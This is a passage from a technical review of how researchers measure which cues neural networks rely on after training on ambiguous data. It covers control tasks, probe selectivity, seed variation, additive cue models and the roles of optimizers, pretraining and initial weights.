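| The learner can't learn one of the cues | Train it on that cue alone | Maze agents could hardly see the shapes of the line and the gem |
| It learns one cue much more easily | Measure how much training each cue needs | Swapping the sizes of two features reversed a ResNet-18's preference |
| It can't handle the new test items | Test it on new items where the cues agree | Transformers that had never seen a relative clause on a subject chose auxiliaries at random |
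| Another property goes with one of the cues | Vary that property separately | Transformers that seemed to output the middle symbol were probably outputting the rarest |

### Two cues that both pass

A single-cue control doesn't show whether the two cues are equally easy to learn. Suppose a network reaches 99% accuracy after 50 training steps on colour alone and 2,000 on shape alone. Both results clear a 95% pass mark. The researchers then train a new copy on the ambiguous set, and it soon labels almost every example correctly by colour.

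Once the network has learned to use colour, further examples change it very little. In standard training, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the right label. With two labels, that probability starts near 0.5. Once colour has raised it to 0.99, the correction has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, so shape would take roughly 50 times as long to learn, or 100,000 steps instead of 2,000. If training stops at 5,000 steps, the network will follow colour, although it could have learned either cue.

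This arithmetic is rough, since many training methods partly compensate for small corrections. Longer training can also change the outcome, as it did for the transformers that began following the main-auxiliary rule long after mastering their training questions. But if a control runs for more steps than the ambiguous training, a cue can pass the control even though the network had too little time to learn it in the ambiguous training.

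Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, found differences of this kind in small LSTMs that classified lists of ten numbers. The easy cue was whether the number 2 appeared. It competed with one of four other cues, and networks could learn each of those four on its own with less than 7.5% error.

The researchers compared the cues' difficulty using description length, the total surprisal of the labels as a network learns them block by block. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) had proposed this use because the total reflects both accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

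| Cue | Description length in bits |
|---|---|
| The number 1 appears | 280 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 80,000 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 120,000 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 250,000 |

A 90% pass mark would not distinguish between these four cues, even though the hardest cue's description is almost 900 times as long as the easiest cue's.

The differences also affected how the networks responded to examples that separated the cues. When the competing cue was the number 1, networks learned to ignore the 2 even if lists with both numbers outnumbered lists with only the 2 by 10,000 to one. When the competing cue was a pair of equal neighbours, networks trained at a ratio of one to one stopped relying on the 2 but made little use of the equal neighbours, unless the training set also had a great many lists with equal neighbours and no 2.

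Adding separating examples, up to about 1% of the training data, tended to move networks from one shallow rule to another. A network that needs many separating examples may therefore be strongly biased toward the easy cue, or may have difficulty learning the other one.

### Fine-tuned controls and excluded models

Warstadt and colleagues infer from the high scores on the control tasks in the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS) that most of their models already encoded the cues. But each control task involves fine-tuning a model on thousands of labelled sentences, which may have taught it the cue.

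The researchers' inference about pretraining is fairly safe for irregular verbs, because the test verbs were new and the model could not have learned about them from the labelled sentences. It is less safe for the main verb in "-ing", because a model could learn to find main verbs during fine-tuning and then do so in new sentence templates. Fine-tuning a network with random weights on the same sentences would help test this possibility. If that network also passed the control, passing it would not be evidence about pretraining.

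The pass mark is also fairly lenient. Warstadt and colleagues required a Matthews correlation of 0.7, which corresponds to 85% accuracy if the errors fall equally on both labels. A model can therefore pass while mislabelling about one sentence in seven, even when there is no competing cue.

Excluding the models that fail a control also changes what an average describes. Suppose six of ten runs fail the control for adjectives and score −0.9 on an ambiguous task with that cue, while the four that pass average −0.2. Excluding the failures changes the average from −0.62 to −0.2. This exclusion is reasonable, since a model that can't recognise adjectives can't show whether it would prefer them. But the new average describes only the runs that learned adjectives well, and these may differ from the others in other ways, such as having had more pretraining.

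### Random labels for testing probes

To find out what a network represented before fine-tuning, researchers can train a probe, or decoder, like those in the image experiments. But the probe may have learned to compute the property itself from simpler information in the activations.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, and their "control task" is a different thing from the ones above. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, chosen from the same 45 labels as the parts of speech that the probe was supposed to predict. "Dog" might always have label 31, whatever the sentence. Grammar is no help in predicting such labels, so a probe can do well only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They then calculated

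selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

The table shows the results for probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early pretrained language model.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on parts of speech. The one with the large hidden layer also memorized nearly all the random labels, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

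In an experiment on ambiguous training, the control task tests the learner, and researchers want the learner to pass because this shows that it can learn the cue. In a probing experiment, Hewitt and Liang's kind of control task instead tests the probe, which is the measuring instrument. Researchers want the probe to do badly on the random labels, because a probe that does well could have reached its accuracy on the real task by memorizing words.

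Comparing selectivity can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probes may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes individual words easier to identify.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that random labels make a task unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same label every time. The best possible model for such a task memorizes the label of each word it has seen and guesses the most common label for the rest.

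*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. Replacing the pretrained network with one that had random weights substantially lowered this accuracy. Low selectivity can therefore reflect how clearly the network represents individual words as well as how much the probe can memorize.

Researchers still use adapted forms of the method. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict success from a language model's activations. These probes could have scored well just by inferring an activation's position and predicting the usual success rate there. The paper therefore also trains comparison probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their shuffled counterparts, so position alone can't explain their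 scores.

### Grading how easily a model extracts each cue

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) replaced the pass mark with a graded measure. They fine-tuned BERT, T5 and other language models to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones, using 20 pairs of cues. In one pair, the intended cue was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the misleading cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. Both cues are present in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence unacceptable but leaves the misleading cue in place.

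The researchers trained each model on each cue separately, with none of its weights frozen, and compared the description lengths:

relative ease of the intended cue = L(misleading cue) / L(intended cue)

They also added different amounts of evidence against the misleading cue to an ambiguous training set of 2,000 sentences, and recorded the smallest amount at which a model performed almost perfectly on test sentences.

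The easier the intended cue was relative to the competing cue, the less evidence the models needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation). When the intended cue was the easier one, models could follow it even after fully ambiguous training. When tested on the intended cue alone, both BERT and T5 learned it with over 99% accuracy in all 20 pairs, so passing that test could not have predicted any of these differences.

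*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later extended the result to models trained by reward. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) reported a related pattern for subject-answer relations that a model had learned in pretraining. New relations derived from these generalized better after fine-tuning if a linear probe could read the answers from the model beforehand. This held even after controlling for how well the model recalled the original relations.

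A graded measure also has problems. Jha and colleagues and Lovering and colleagues measured the same four number-list cues in similar small LSTMs, but found different orders of difficulty. Equal neighbours were harder than equal first and last numbers in the earlier paper (250,000 bits against 120,000), but easier in the later one (242,000 against 398,000). Several of these totals exceed the 200,000 bits needed to encode 200,000 yes-or-no labels without any learning. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to networks that overfitted the small early blocks, so the totals partly measure overfitting.

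Lim and colleagues found that a cue's measured availability rose when the cue matched the label more often. Their measure also missed a shortcut that a network learned after another shortcut. An estimate of how easy a cue is to learn, made on one training set, may therefore not hold for a set with different correlations.

### Unfamiliar test items and unnoticed properties

The auxiliary sentences in MSGS test whether a learner can handle unfamiliar items, but either cue gives the right label. A network that recognises "the" in new sentence templates but can't find the main verb there would label every auxiliary sentence correctly. It would then follow "the" on the conflict set and seem to prefer that cue. Warstadt and colleagues addressed this possibility by using new templates in the single-cue control tests too.

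A control is weakest against a property nobody has noticed, because it can have the same flaw as the experiment. Suppose that, as a control, Kharitonov and Chaabouni had trained transformers to output the middle symbol of strings such as "aabaa" and "bbabb". A network that output the rarest symbol would have passed, because the rarest symbol is always in the middle. Wilson and Frank exposed this counting rule by moving the rarest symbol, and they recommend considering the widest possible range of rules before attributing a bias to a learner. Unnoticed properties are easier to guard against with image generators, because researchers can randomize position, size and tilt without first suspecting any of them.

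### Preference for a cue or resemblance to examples

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) uses several training sets to separate two tendencies that a single conflict test confounds. A learner may prefer one cue to another, and it may also judge a new item by its overall resemblance to training examples, using every cue at once. Psychologists call the second tendency exemplar-based generalization.

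In the illustration, green things are "daxes" and purple things are "feps", and shape is irrelevant. Separate copies of the learner train under three conditions, and each is tested on a green circle.

| Condition | Training examples | Answer from one cue | Answer from resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond: dax. Purple circle: fep | Dax by colour, fep by shape | Tie |
| Zero-shot | Green diamond: dax. Purple diamond: fep | Dax | Dax |
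| Partial exposure | The zero-shot examples, plus purple circle: fep | Dax | Tie |

The cue-conflict condition is an ordinary ambiguous training set. The zero-shot condition is a control that shows whether the learner can use colour and apply it to a shape it has never seen. Partial exposure adds a purple circle labelled "fep". A learner using colour can already label this circle correctly, but a learner that relies on resemblance can now compare it with the green circle.

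With A as the accuracy on the withheld combination, the two measures are

FLB = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

EvR = A(zero-shot) − A(partial exposure)

Feature-level bias (FLB) runs from −0.5, a complete preference for the irrelevant cue, to 0.5, a complete preference for the intended one. The exemplar-versus-rule measure (EvR) is 0 for a learner that ignores the extra examples and rises as the learner relies more on resemblance.

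| Learner | Task | FLB | EvR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Points in a plane | None, by design | 0 |
| Small neural networks | Points in a plane | None, by design | Intermediate, higher in larger networks |
| Gaussian process | Points in a plane | None, by design | High |
| LSTM | Film reviews | −0.30 | 0.54 |
| ResNets | Photographs of faces | Varied by pair of cues | Positive, even for cues with no FLB |

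The linear classifier and the Gaussian process served as checks on the EvR measure. A linear classifier can't make its use of one cue depend on the other, while this kind of Gaussian process predicts labels from similarity to its training examples. As expected, the linear classifier scored at the low end and the Gaussian process at the high end. Narrowing the range over which examples counted as similar raised the Gaussian process's EvR further.

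For the film reviews, the intended cue was sentiment and the irrelevant cue was whether the word "film" appeared. The LSTM scored 84% in the zero-shot condition, so it could classify sentiment in reviews containing a word absent from its training data. It scored 19.7% in cue conflict and 30.1% in partial exposure. A learner relying only on resemblance would find the partial-exposure test reviews equally similar to both classes and score about 50%, so the LSTM's bias toward "film" probably lowered that score too. The two measures are therefore not independent, and in the face experiments they were correlated across pairs of cues.

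In the face experiments, a small ResNet learned to identify men from photographs that included blond women but no blond men. It then recognised blond men as men 60% of the time. When Dasgupta and colleagues removed the blond women from training, the rate rose to 75%. Across the experiments, the depth and width of the ResNets made no clear difference to EvR.

A high EvR doesn't prove that a network compares new items with stored examples. A network could instead learn the rule "dax only if green and a diamond", which fits every example in the partial-exposure set but misclassifies a green circle. Dasgupta and colleagues would count this network as exemplar-based because it uses both cues, even though it doesn't need to remember any example.

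They also argue that EvR measures more than sensitivity to a correlation between the cues. To show this, they built another training set with the same correlation as partial exposure (0.58), and accuracy on the faces stayed close to the zero-shot level. But 12.5% of the examples in that set had the same combination of cues as the test, which would help almost any learner. The comparison shows that the correlation alone doesn't determine the answers, which is weaker than showing that EvR separates two biases.

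### Whether to make the cues equally difficult

Researchers disagree about whether to remove differences in how easily cues are learned before looking for a bias. Wolff and Wolff treat such differences as a confound, and their ResNet-18 lost its preferences once they accounted for the size of each feature. With size held constant, they could still make the network rely less on a blue circle by varying its hue at random or by moving its colour towards that of a green circle in another class. They warn that an experimenter can create or hide a preference through such choices, as with the textured backgrounds of the stylized pictures.

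Lovering and colleagues take the opposite view, that the ease with which a model extracts a cue can be seen as its inductive bias. Dasgupta and colleagues likewise define feature-level bias by which cue a system finds easier to learn. The title of *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) expresses a similar idea. If they are right, equalising difficulty removes what the experiment was meant to measure. Suppose researchers adjust some pictures until a network needs 500 steps to learn either colour or shape, and then find no preference. They have evidence that ease caused the earlier preference, but the network will still follow colour in pictures where colour is easier.

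It is also unclear which learner the cues should be balanced for. Pictures that are balanced for a ResNet may favour colour for a transformer. Researchers could make a separate balanced set for each network, but they would then be comparing architectures on different data, and the balancing would have removed much of the difference between the architectures.

A cue can be easy to learn because of the picture or because of the learner, and part of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same. The size of a coloured circle is a property of the picture. If a preference for colour disappears when the circle shrinks, it was not a general preference for colour, and a researcher who claims one should have controlled for size. A linear layer can compute the value of a single digit but not whether two digits differ, however large the numbers that represent them. This difficulty comes from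 the learner, so an account of the learner's bias should include it.

In their work on shortcuts, Hermann and colleagues varied availability directly instead of choosing a single level of difficulty, so their results show that availability affects which cue a network relies on. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that their own correlations don't establish this for language models. One way to test it would be to train a language model on an intermediate task that makes one cue easier to extract, then repeat the ambiguous fine-tuning and see whether the model relies on a different cue.

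## What answers on conflict cases show about preference, mixing and availability

Suppose researchers train 100 networks on the red triangles and blue squares from the first example, changing only the random seed, and test each network on 100 conflict cases. Of the 10,000 answers, 5,000 match colour and 5,000 match shape. At least four very different populations of networks could produce this 50% split.

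| What the networks do | Colour score of each network | Networks choosing colour on each case | Confidence | Tests with one cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half follow colour and half follow shape | 0% or 100% | 50% | High | Each network can use one cue |
| All follow colour on large objects and shape on small ones | 50% | 0% or 100% | High | Colour works on large objects, shape on small ones |
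| All add up two cues of nearly equal weight | Often near 50% | Varies | Low | Both cues work |
| All guess | Near 50% | Near 50% | Usually low | Neither cue works |

Scores for individual networks usually show whether a population is split between two rules, because guessing produces a much narrower spread. If networks guess on 100 cases, their scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so about 95 networks in 100 would score between 40% and 60%. But networks that switch rules according to size also score 50% each, and only a breakdown by case distinguishes them from networks that guess.

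Confidence, the probability that a network gives to its chosen label, helps to identify networks that add up the cues, because their confidence is high when the cues agree and low when they conflict. A guessing network may be confident for arbitrary reasons, so researchers also need to test each cue alone and to test new items on which the cues agree. A network can fail these tests despite perfect training accuracy if it memorized the training examples or if the test items are too unfamiliar. With more than two labels, researchers also need to count the answers that match neither cue, which the shape-bias ratio leaves out.

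A score can also depend on when training stops. Qin and colleagues counted a run as committed to a rule if it scored above 95% or below 5% on the conflict set. In one of their unstable runs, a score near 50% might have become 80% or 20% a few thousand steps later.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that averages over seeds can hide what changes as networks get larger. On some tasks, including grammatical generalization, networks trained from different seeds formed two clusters, and the chance of being in the better cluster changed gradually with size. If that chance rises from 20% to 60%, the average improves smoothly even though no single network is half-way between the clusters. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) similarly describes Pythia language models, trained with ten seeds at each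 of five sizes, improving abruptly during training when they learned the attention patterns a task needed.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. The paper reports results by run and by type of sentence.

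The training data was ambiguous, though not by design, because a network could do well on it with the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from any other that contains all its words. On new, ordinary sentence pairs, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two networks gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

The researchers then tested the networks on pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often the networks correctly labeled the second sentence as not following from the first.

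| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

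The networks' scores ranged from 4% to 76%, a wider spread than guessing would produce, though the means of 41% and 45% might suggest guessing. The networks don't divide neatly into two groups either, since even the best one on the first type of pair got a third of them wrong. Sentence type also matters, as almost every network failed on the passives. The mean over all pairs of this kind, including one type not shown here, was 28%, which combines large differences between seeds and between sentences.

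Eight of the 9,815 ordinary pairs split the networks exactly in half. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these pairs lie close to a decision boundary that is much the same in every network. An even split can therefore come either from nearly identical networks or from networks that have learned different rules.

### Separate valleys for separate rules

McCoy and colleagues suspected that training can end in many different places that fit the data equally well, so that small accidents decide between them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested this idea on the same fine-tuned networks by mixing the weights of two at a time:

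mixed weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B)

As α goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from network B to network A. If both networks have an error of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has an error of 0.7, there is a barrier of 0.3 between them. If the error never rises along the line, the two networks lie in the same basin.

Barriers were low among the five networks that relied most on word overlap and among the five that relied on it least, but high between the two groups. The researchers sorted all the networks by the barriers between them and found two clusters. Networks in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one tended to use a different shortcut that requires some knowledge of how words group into phrases.

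Longer training did not bring the clusters together. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted into the larger one, but those near the centre moved further into their own cluster.

However, the networks in the two clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, and Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters could reflect this rather than the difference in shortcuts. When the researchers mixed two networks that relied on word overlap, error on the word-overlap pairs fell. The same basin evidently contained networks less dependent on the shortcut than the ones training had found, so a basin doesn't completely determine a network's behaviour.

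### Adding up two cues

A network need not choose between rules at all. In the simplest alternative, it adds up the evidence from both cues:

answer = sign of (w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2)

Let cue 1 be colour and cue 2 be shape. Each cue is positive if it points to label A and negative if it points to B, and its magnitude is how strongly it appears in the picture. The weights w₁ and w₂ stay fixed after training. Suppose w₁ is 2, w₂ is 1.5, and the input is a blue triangle, whose colour points to B and whose shape points to A.

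| Test picture | Colour | Shape | Weighted sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues at training strength | −1 | +1 | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | B, by colour |
| Colour faded by half | −0.5 | +1 | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5 | A, by shape |
| Shape twice as strong | −1 | +2 | −2 + 3 = +1 | A, by shape |
| Colour alone | −1 | 0 | −2 | B |
| Shape alone | 0 | +1 | +1.5 | A |

The network seems to prefer colour on the first picture and shape on the next two, although nothing inside it has changed. Its answer switches from colour to shape once shape is more than about 1.33 (2/1.5) times as strong as colour. A conflict score of 50% would mean that half the test pictures exceed this ratio, so the score depends on the pictures as much as on the network. Trained networks behaved similarly when Tartaglini and colleagues faded the textured backgrounds of their test pictures.

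This model also complicates the test by seed. Suppose one network gives colour a weight of 1.51 and shape a weight of 1.49, and another has these weights reversed. The networks are almost identical, but if both cues are equally strong in every test picture, the first follows colour every time and the second follows shape every time. Their scores of 100% and 0% then suggest opposite rules. Measuring confidence shows how slight each preference is. With the usual formula for turning a sum into a probability, each network gives its chosen label a probability of about 50.5% when the cues conflict, compared with 95% when they agree.

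It can be just as hard to tell whether a network adds the cues or switches between them. A network that adds them will follow shape on pictures with strong shapes and colour on the rest, as though it had a different rule for each group. Researchers can check by taking a picture where the cues conflict and strengthening the cue the network isn't following in small steps. If the network adds the cues, its confidence falls smoothly to 50% and then rises in favour of the other cue's answer. The point where it reaches 50% depends only on the ratio of the two cues' strengths.

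For this reason, Hermann and colleagues, in their work on shortcuts, tested each network on a grid of 900 inputs instead of a single pair of strengths. The grid crossed 30 values of one cue with 30 values of the other, and they compared how closely the network's answers tracked each cue over the whole grid. The result still depends on the range of the grid, but one unusually strong cue can't determine it.

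### Decodable, influential and decisive

Researchers often conflate three claims about a cue: that it can be decoded from the network's activations, that changing it changes the network's output, and, most strongly, that it determines the answer when it conflicts with another cue. In the additive example, shape affects every output, but at normal strength the other cue determines the answer when the two conflict. If the weight on shape were zero, shape would have no influence, but a classifier applied to the network's earlier layers might still recover it perfectly.

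Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured all three. In one experiment, they took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to tell land birds from waterbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds. The table gives its accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background, then on birds against plain grey.

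| Training pictures in which bird and background agree | Worst combination | Bird on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row, which was trained on an ambiguous set, recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the others did. The bird therefore clearly influenced its answers, although it often answered according to the background when the two conflicted. The researchers also found that a network trained on Waterbirds came close to the additive model, in that its score for a label on a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

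These results don't show that the network preferred backgrounds. In a second version, the researchers trained networks to label the background instead. When bird and background always agree, every training label fits both, so the two versions are the same task. A network that simply followed backgrounds would have scored close to 100% on the second version. The trained network scored 36.1% on its worst combination, so it mostly followed the bird on some conflict pictures. The standard training set had over three times as many pictures with one label as with the other, and a lean towards the more common label could produce low scores on both versions.

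Removing a cue can also bias a test. In another experiment, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder cue below. Blacking out the top half may not isolate the harder cue. As Kirichenko and colleagues point out, a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat an empty space as a 1.

Researchers have also kept everything a network had learned except its last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which the cues were independent. They tried this on a small network trained on coloured handwritten digits whose colour always matched the label. Its accuracy on its worst combination of digit and colour rose from 0% to 77.3%. The original network had seemed to ignore the digit's shape completely, but its earlier layers contained enough information to classify most digits by shape.

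That doesn't prove that the network learned about shape from the ambiguous examples. Shape may have been partly decodable before training, and the new layer learned from examples that separated the cues. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this for the two-part pictures by training a network on the top halves alone, then fitting a new last layer to the complete pictures. This network reached about 92% when the lower cue was another digit or an item of clothing. A network trained on complete pictures whose halves always agreed did clearly better for digits (99%), but only about as well for clothing.

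Pretraining explains much of the result for birds. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 88.7% on its worst combination after the researchers fitted a new last layer to balanced bird pictures. For a network trained from scratch on the standard set, where the cues agreed in 95% of pictures, a new last layer raised the score on the worst combination from 6.9% to only 53.9%.

Training a new last layer doesn't always recover a losing cue. When each picture had a digit above a car or truck and the two always agreed, the vehicle, which was the harder cue, remained difficult to recover. Training can also suppress the losing cue, as it sometimes did with Hermann and Lampinen's synthetic images. In networks trained on photographs, the last layer accounts for only part of the texture bias. Retraining it on pictures with misleading textures raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%,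 while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

A decoder's failure to find a cue is only weak evidence that the network lacks it, because another kind of decoder might succeed. Lampinen and colleagues raise a related worry that the cues researchers find inside networks may be a biased sample that favours certain kinds of computation.

### Whose bias the answers measure

Inductive bias has many possible sources, so a result such as "transformers follow colour" may have little to do with the transformer architecture. In the additive model, for example, the preference can come entirely from the starting weights. When colour and shape always agree and are equally strong, the training labels constrain only w₁ + w₂. Ordinary gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. A network that starts with weights of 1 and 0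 might finish with 4 and 3 and follow colour, while one that starts with 0 and 1 would finish with 3 and 4 and follow shape.

The optimizer, which turns errors into changes in the weights, can matter just as much. Suppose colour is twice as strong as shape in training and both weights start at zero. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, so the weights end in the ratio 2 to 1. Adam rescales each weight's changes by the size of its recent gradients, so the weights end up roughly equal. If the two cues then conflict in test pictures with a colour strength of 2 and a shape strength of 3, colour outweighs shape by 4 to 3 in the network trained with gradient descent, while shape outweighs colour by about 3 to 2 in the one trained with Adam.

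Larger networks show such effects too. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on labels that were the product of several hidden plus and minus signs, so missing even one sign made the rest useless. With ten signs, accuracy was 84.8% using gradient descent with momentum, 78.1% using Adam and 75.0% using Muon, a newer optimizer. All three did well with up to eight signs and were close to chance with thirteen or more, so testing only one number of signs could have suggested that the optimizer makes no difference.

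In another of Zhang and Liu's tasks, one of three relations between inputs and labels appeared in only 10% of examples. Muon scored 67.6% on those examples and gradient descent with momentum scored 55.6%. When Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights attached to random background inputs, which had nothing to do with the label, the scores rose to 84.4% for Muon and 84.9% for gradient descent. Muon's advantage therefore depended on the network being able to adjust those weights. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each condition, so the comparison is between whole training procedures.

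The training objective changed which rule models learned in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments on question formation, and pretraining did so in Mueller and colleagues'. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights, and the resulting networks still differed in which shortcuts they used. Juneja and colleagues suggest thinking of pretraining as a prior over basins in the loss landscape, which makes some basins more likely but does not always determine which one a run reaches.

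Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked how far initial weights can make up for differences in architecture. They used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks to find a starting point from which it can learn a new one quickly:

adapted weights = initial weights − step sizes × gradient on the new task

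Meta-learning adjusts both the initial weights and the step sizes. The researchers trained 430 models this way. In one task, the networks had to tell apart 20 handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each. Guessing would score 5%.

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, one step | Start learned from ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
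| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Convolutional networks did far better than transformers when both started from random weights, which fits the common view that convolution suits images. With meta-learned initial weights, the transformer did better than a convolutional network with random ones, and most of the gap between the two architectures disappeared. The gap widened again when the learned weights came from ancient alphabets alone, so architecture mattered more when the new characters differed from those used in meta-learning.

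On a simpler task, learning concepts such as "red and small" from five labelled objects, meta-learning reduced the differences between architectures and between ways of presenting the objects. Accuracy ranged from 63.5% to 73.4% when the networks started from random weights, and from 82.3% to 85.8% when they started from meta-learned weights. In a task on remainders after division, though, every architecture failed badly when the divisors were far outside the range used in meta-learning.

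Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with initial weights, except when a network has to generalize far beyond its earlier tasks. Their method also learns the step sizes, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the initial weights, and they measured accuracy on new tasks rather than choices between two matching cues. Still, when two architectures with random initial weights make different choices after ambiguous training, the difference may disappear with other initial weights.

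### From choices to representations

Even a bias that holds across seeds and test items reveals little about the learner's internal representations or how it processes them. *On the hazards of relating representations and inductive biases* (2023) warns against inferring these from biases in research on people. Some models that use Bayes' rule to choose among logical formulas or short programs predict people's answers well, and some researchers take this as evidence that people think in a similar symbolic language. The commentary objects that this confuses two levels of description: which hypotheses a learner favours given some data, and the representations and steps by which it reaches them.

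*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023) provides a counterexample, in which researchers gave neural networks a strong bias taken from a Bayesian model with symbolic hypotheses. The networks learned quickly, as a learner with such hypotheses would, but stored what they learned as ordinary lists of continuous numbers. Similarly, a network that always moves the main auxiliary may have no parse tree, and one that always follows colour need not contain the rule "A if red".

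### Whether "preference" is the right word

When we say someone prefers tea to coffee, we ordinarily mean that they could have either and would usually choose tea again tomorrow, even in a different cup. Some results on conflict cases don't show a preference in this sense. The maze agents that chose a yellow gem over a red line often could not see the line, so they often didn't have both options. The additive model's choice isn't stable, because it changes when one cue becomes stronger.

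The word "preference" fits Brown and Young's maze agents better, because each agent's choices among many objects were largely consistent. Economists usually require this kind of consistency before they infer preferences from choices. Testing for it takes many comparisons, but most experiments with ambiguous training sets make only one. Consistent choices also don't show what attitude, if any, a model has. In Baines and colleagues' shipping task, a few contrary examples reversed a model's choices while its stated preference for rules over profit stayed about the same.

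"Reliance" and "disposition" suggest less about a learner's motives, but a claim that uses either word still has to include how the learner was trained and how strong each cue was in the test. In the additive example, "the network relies on colour" is true of the first test picture and false of the second, while the weights of 2 and 1.5 correctly predict its answer to both.
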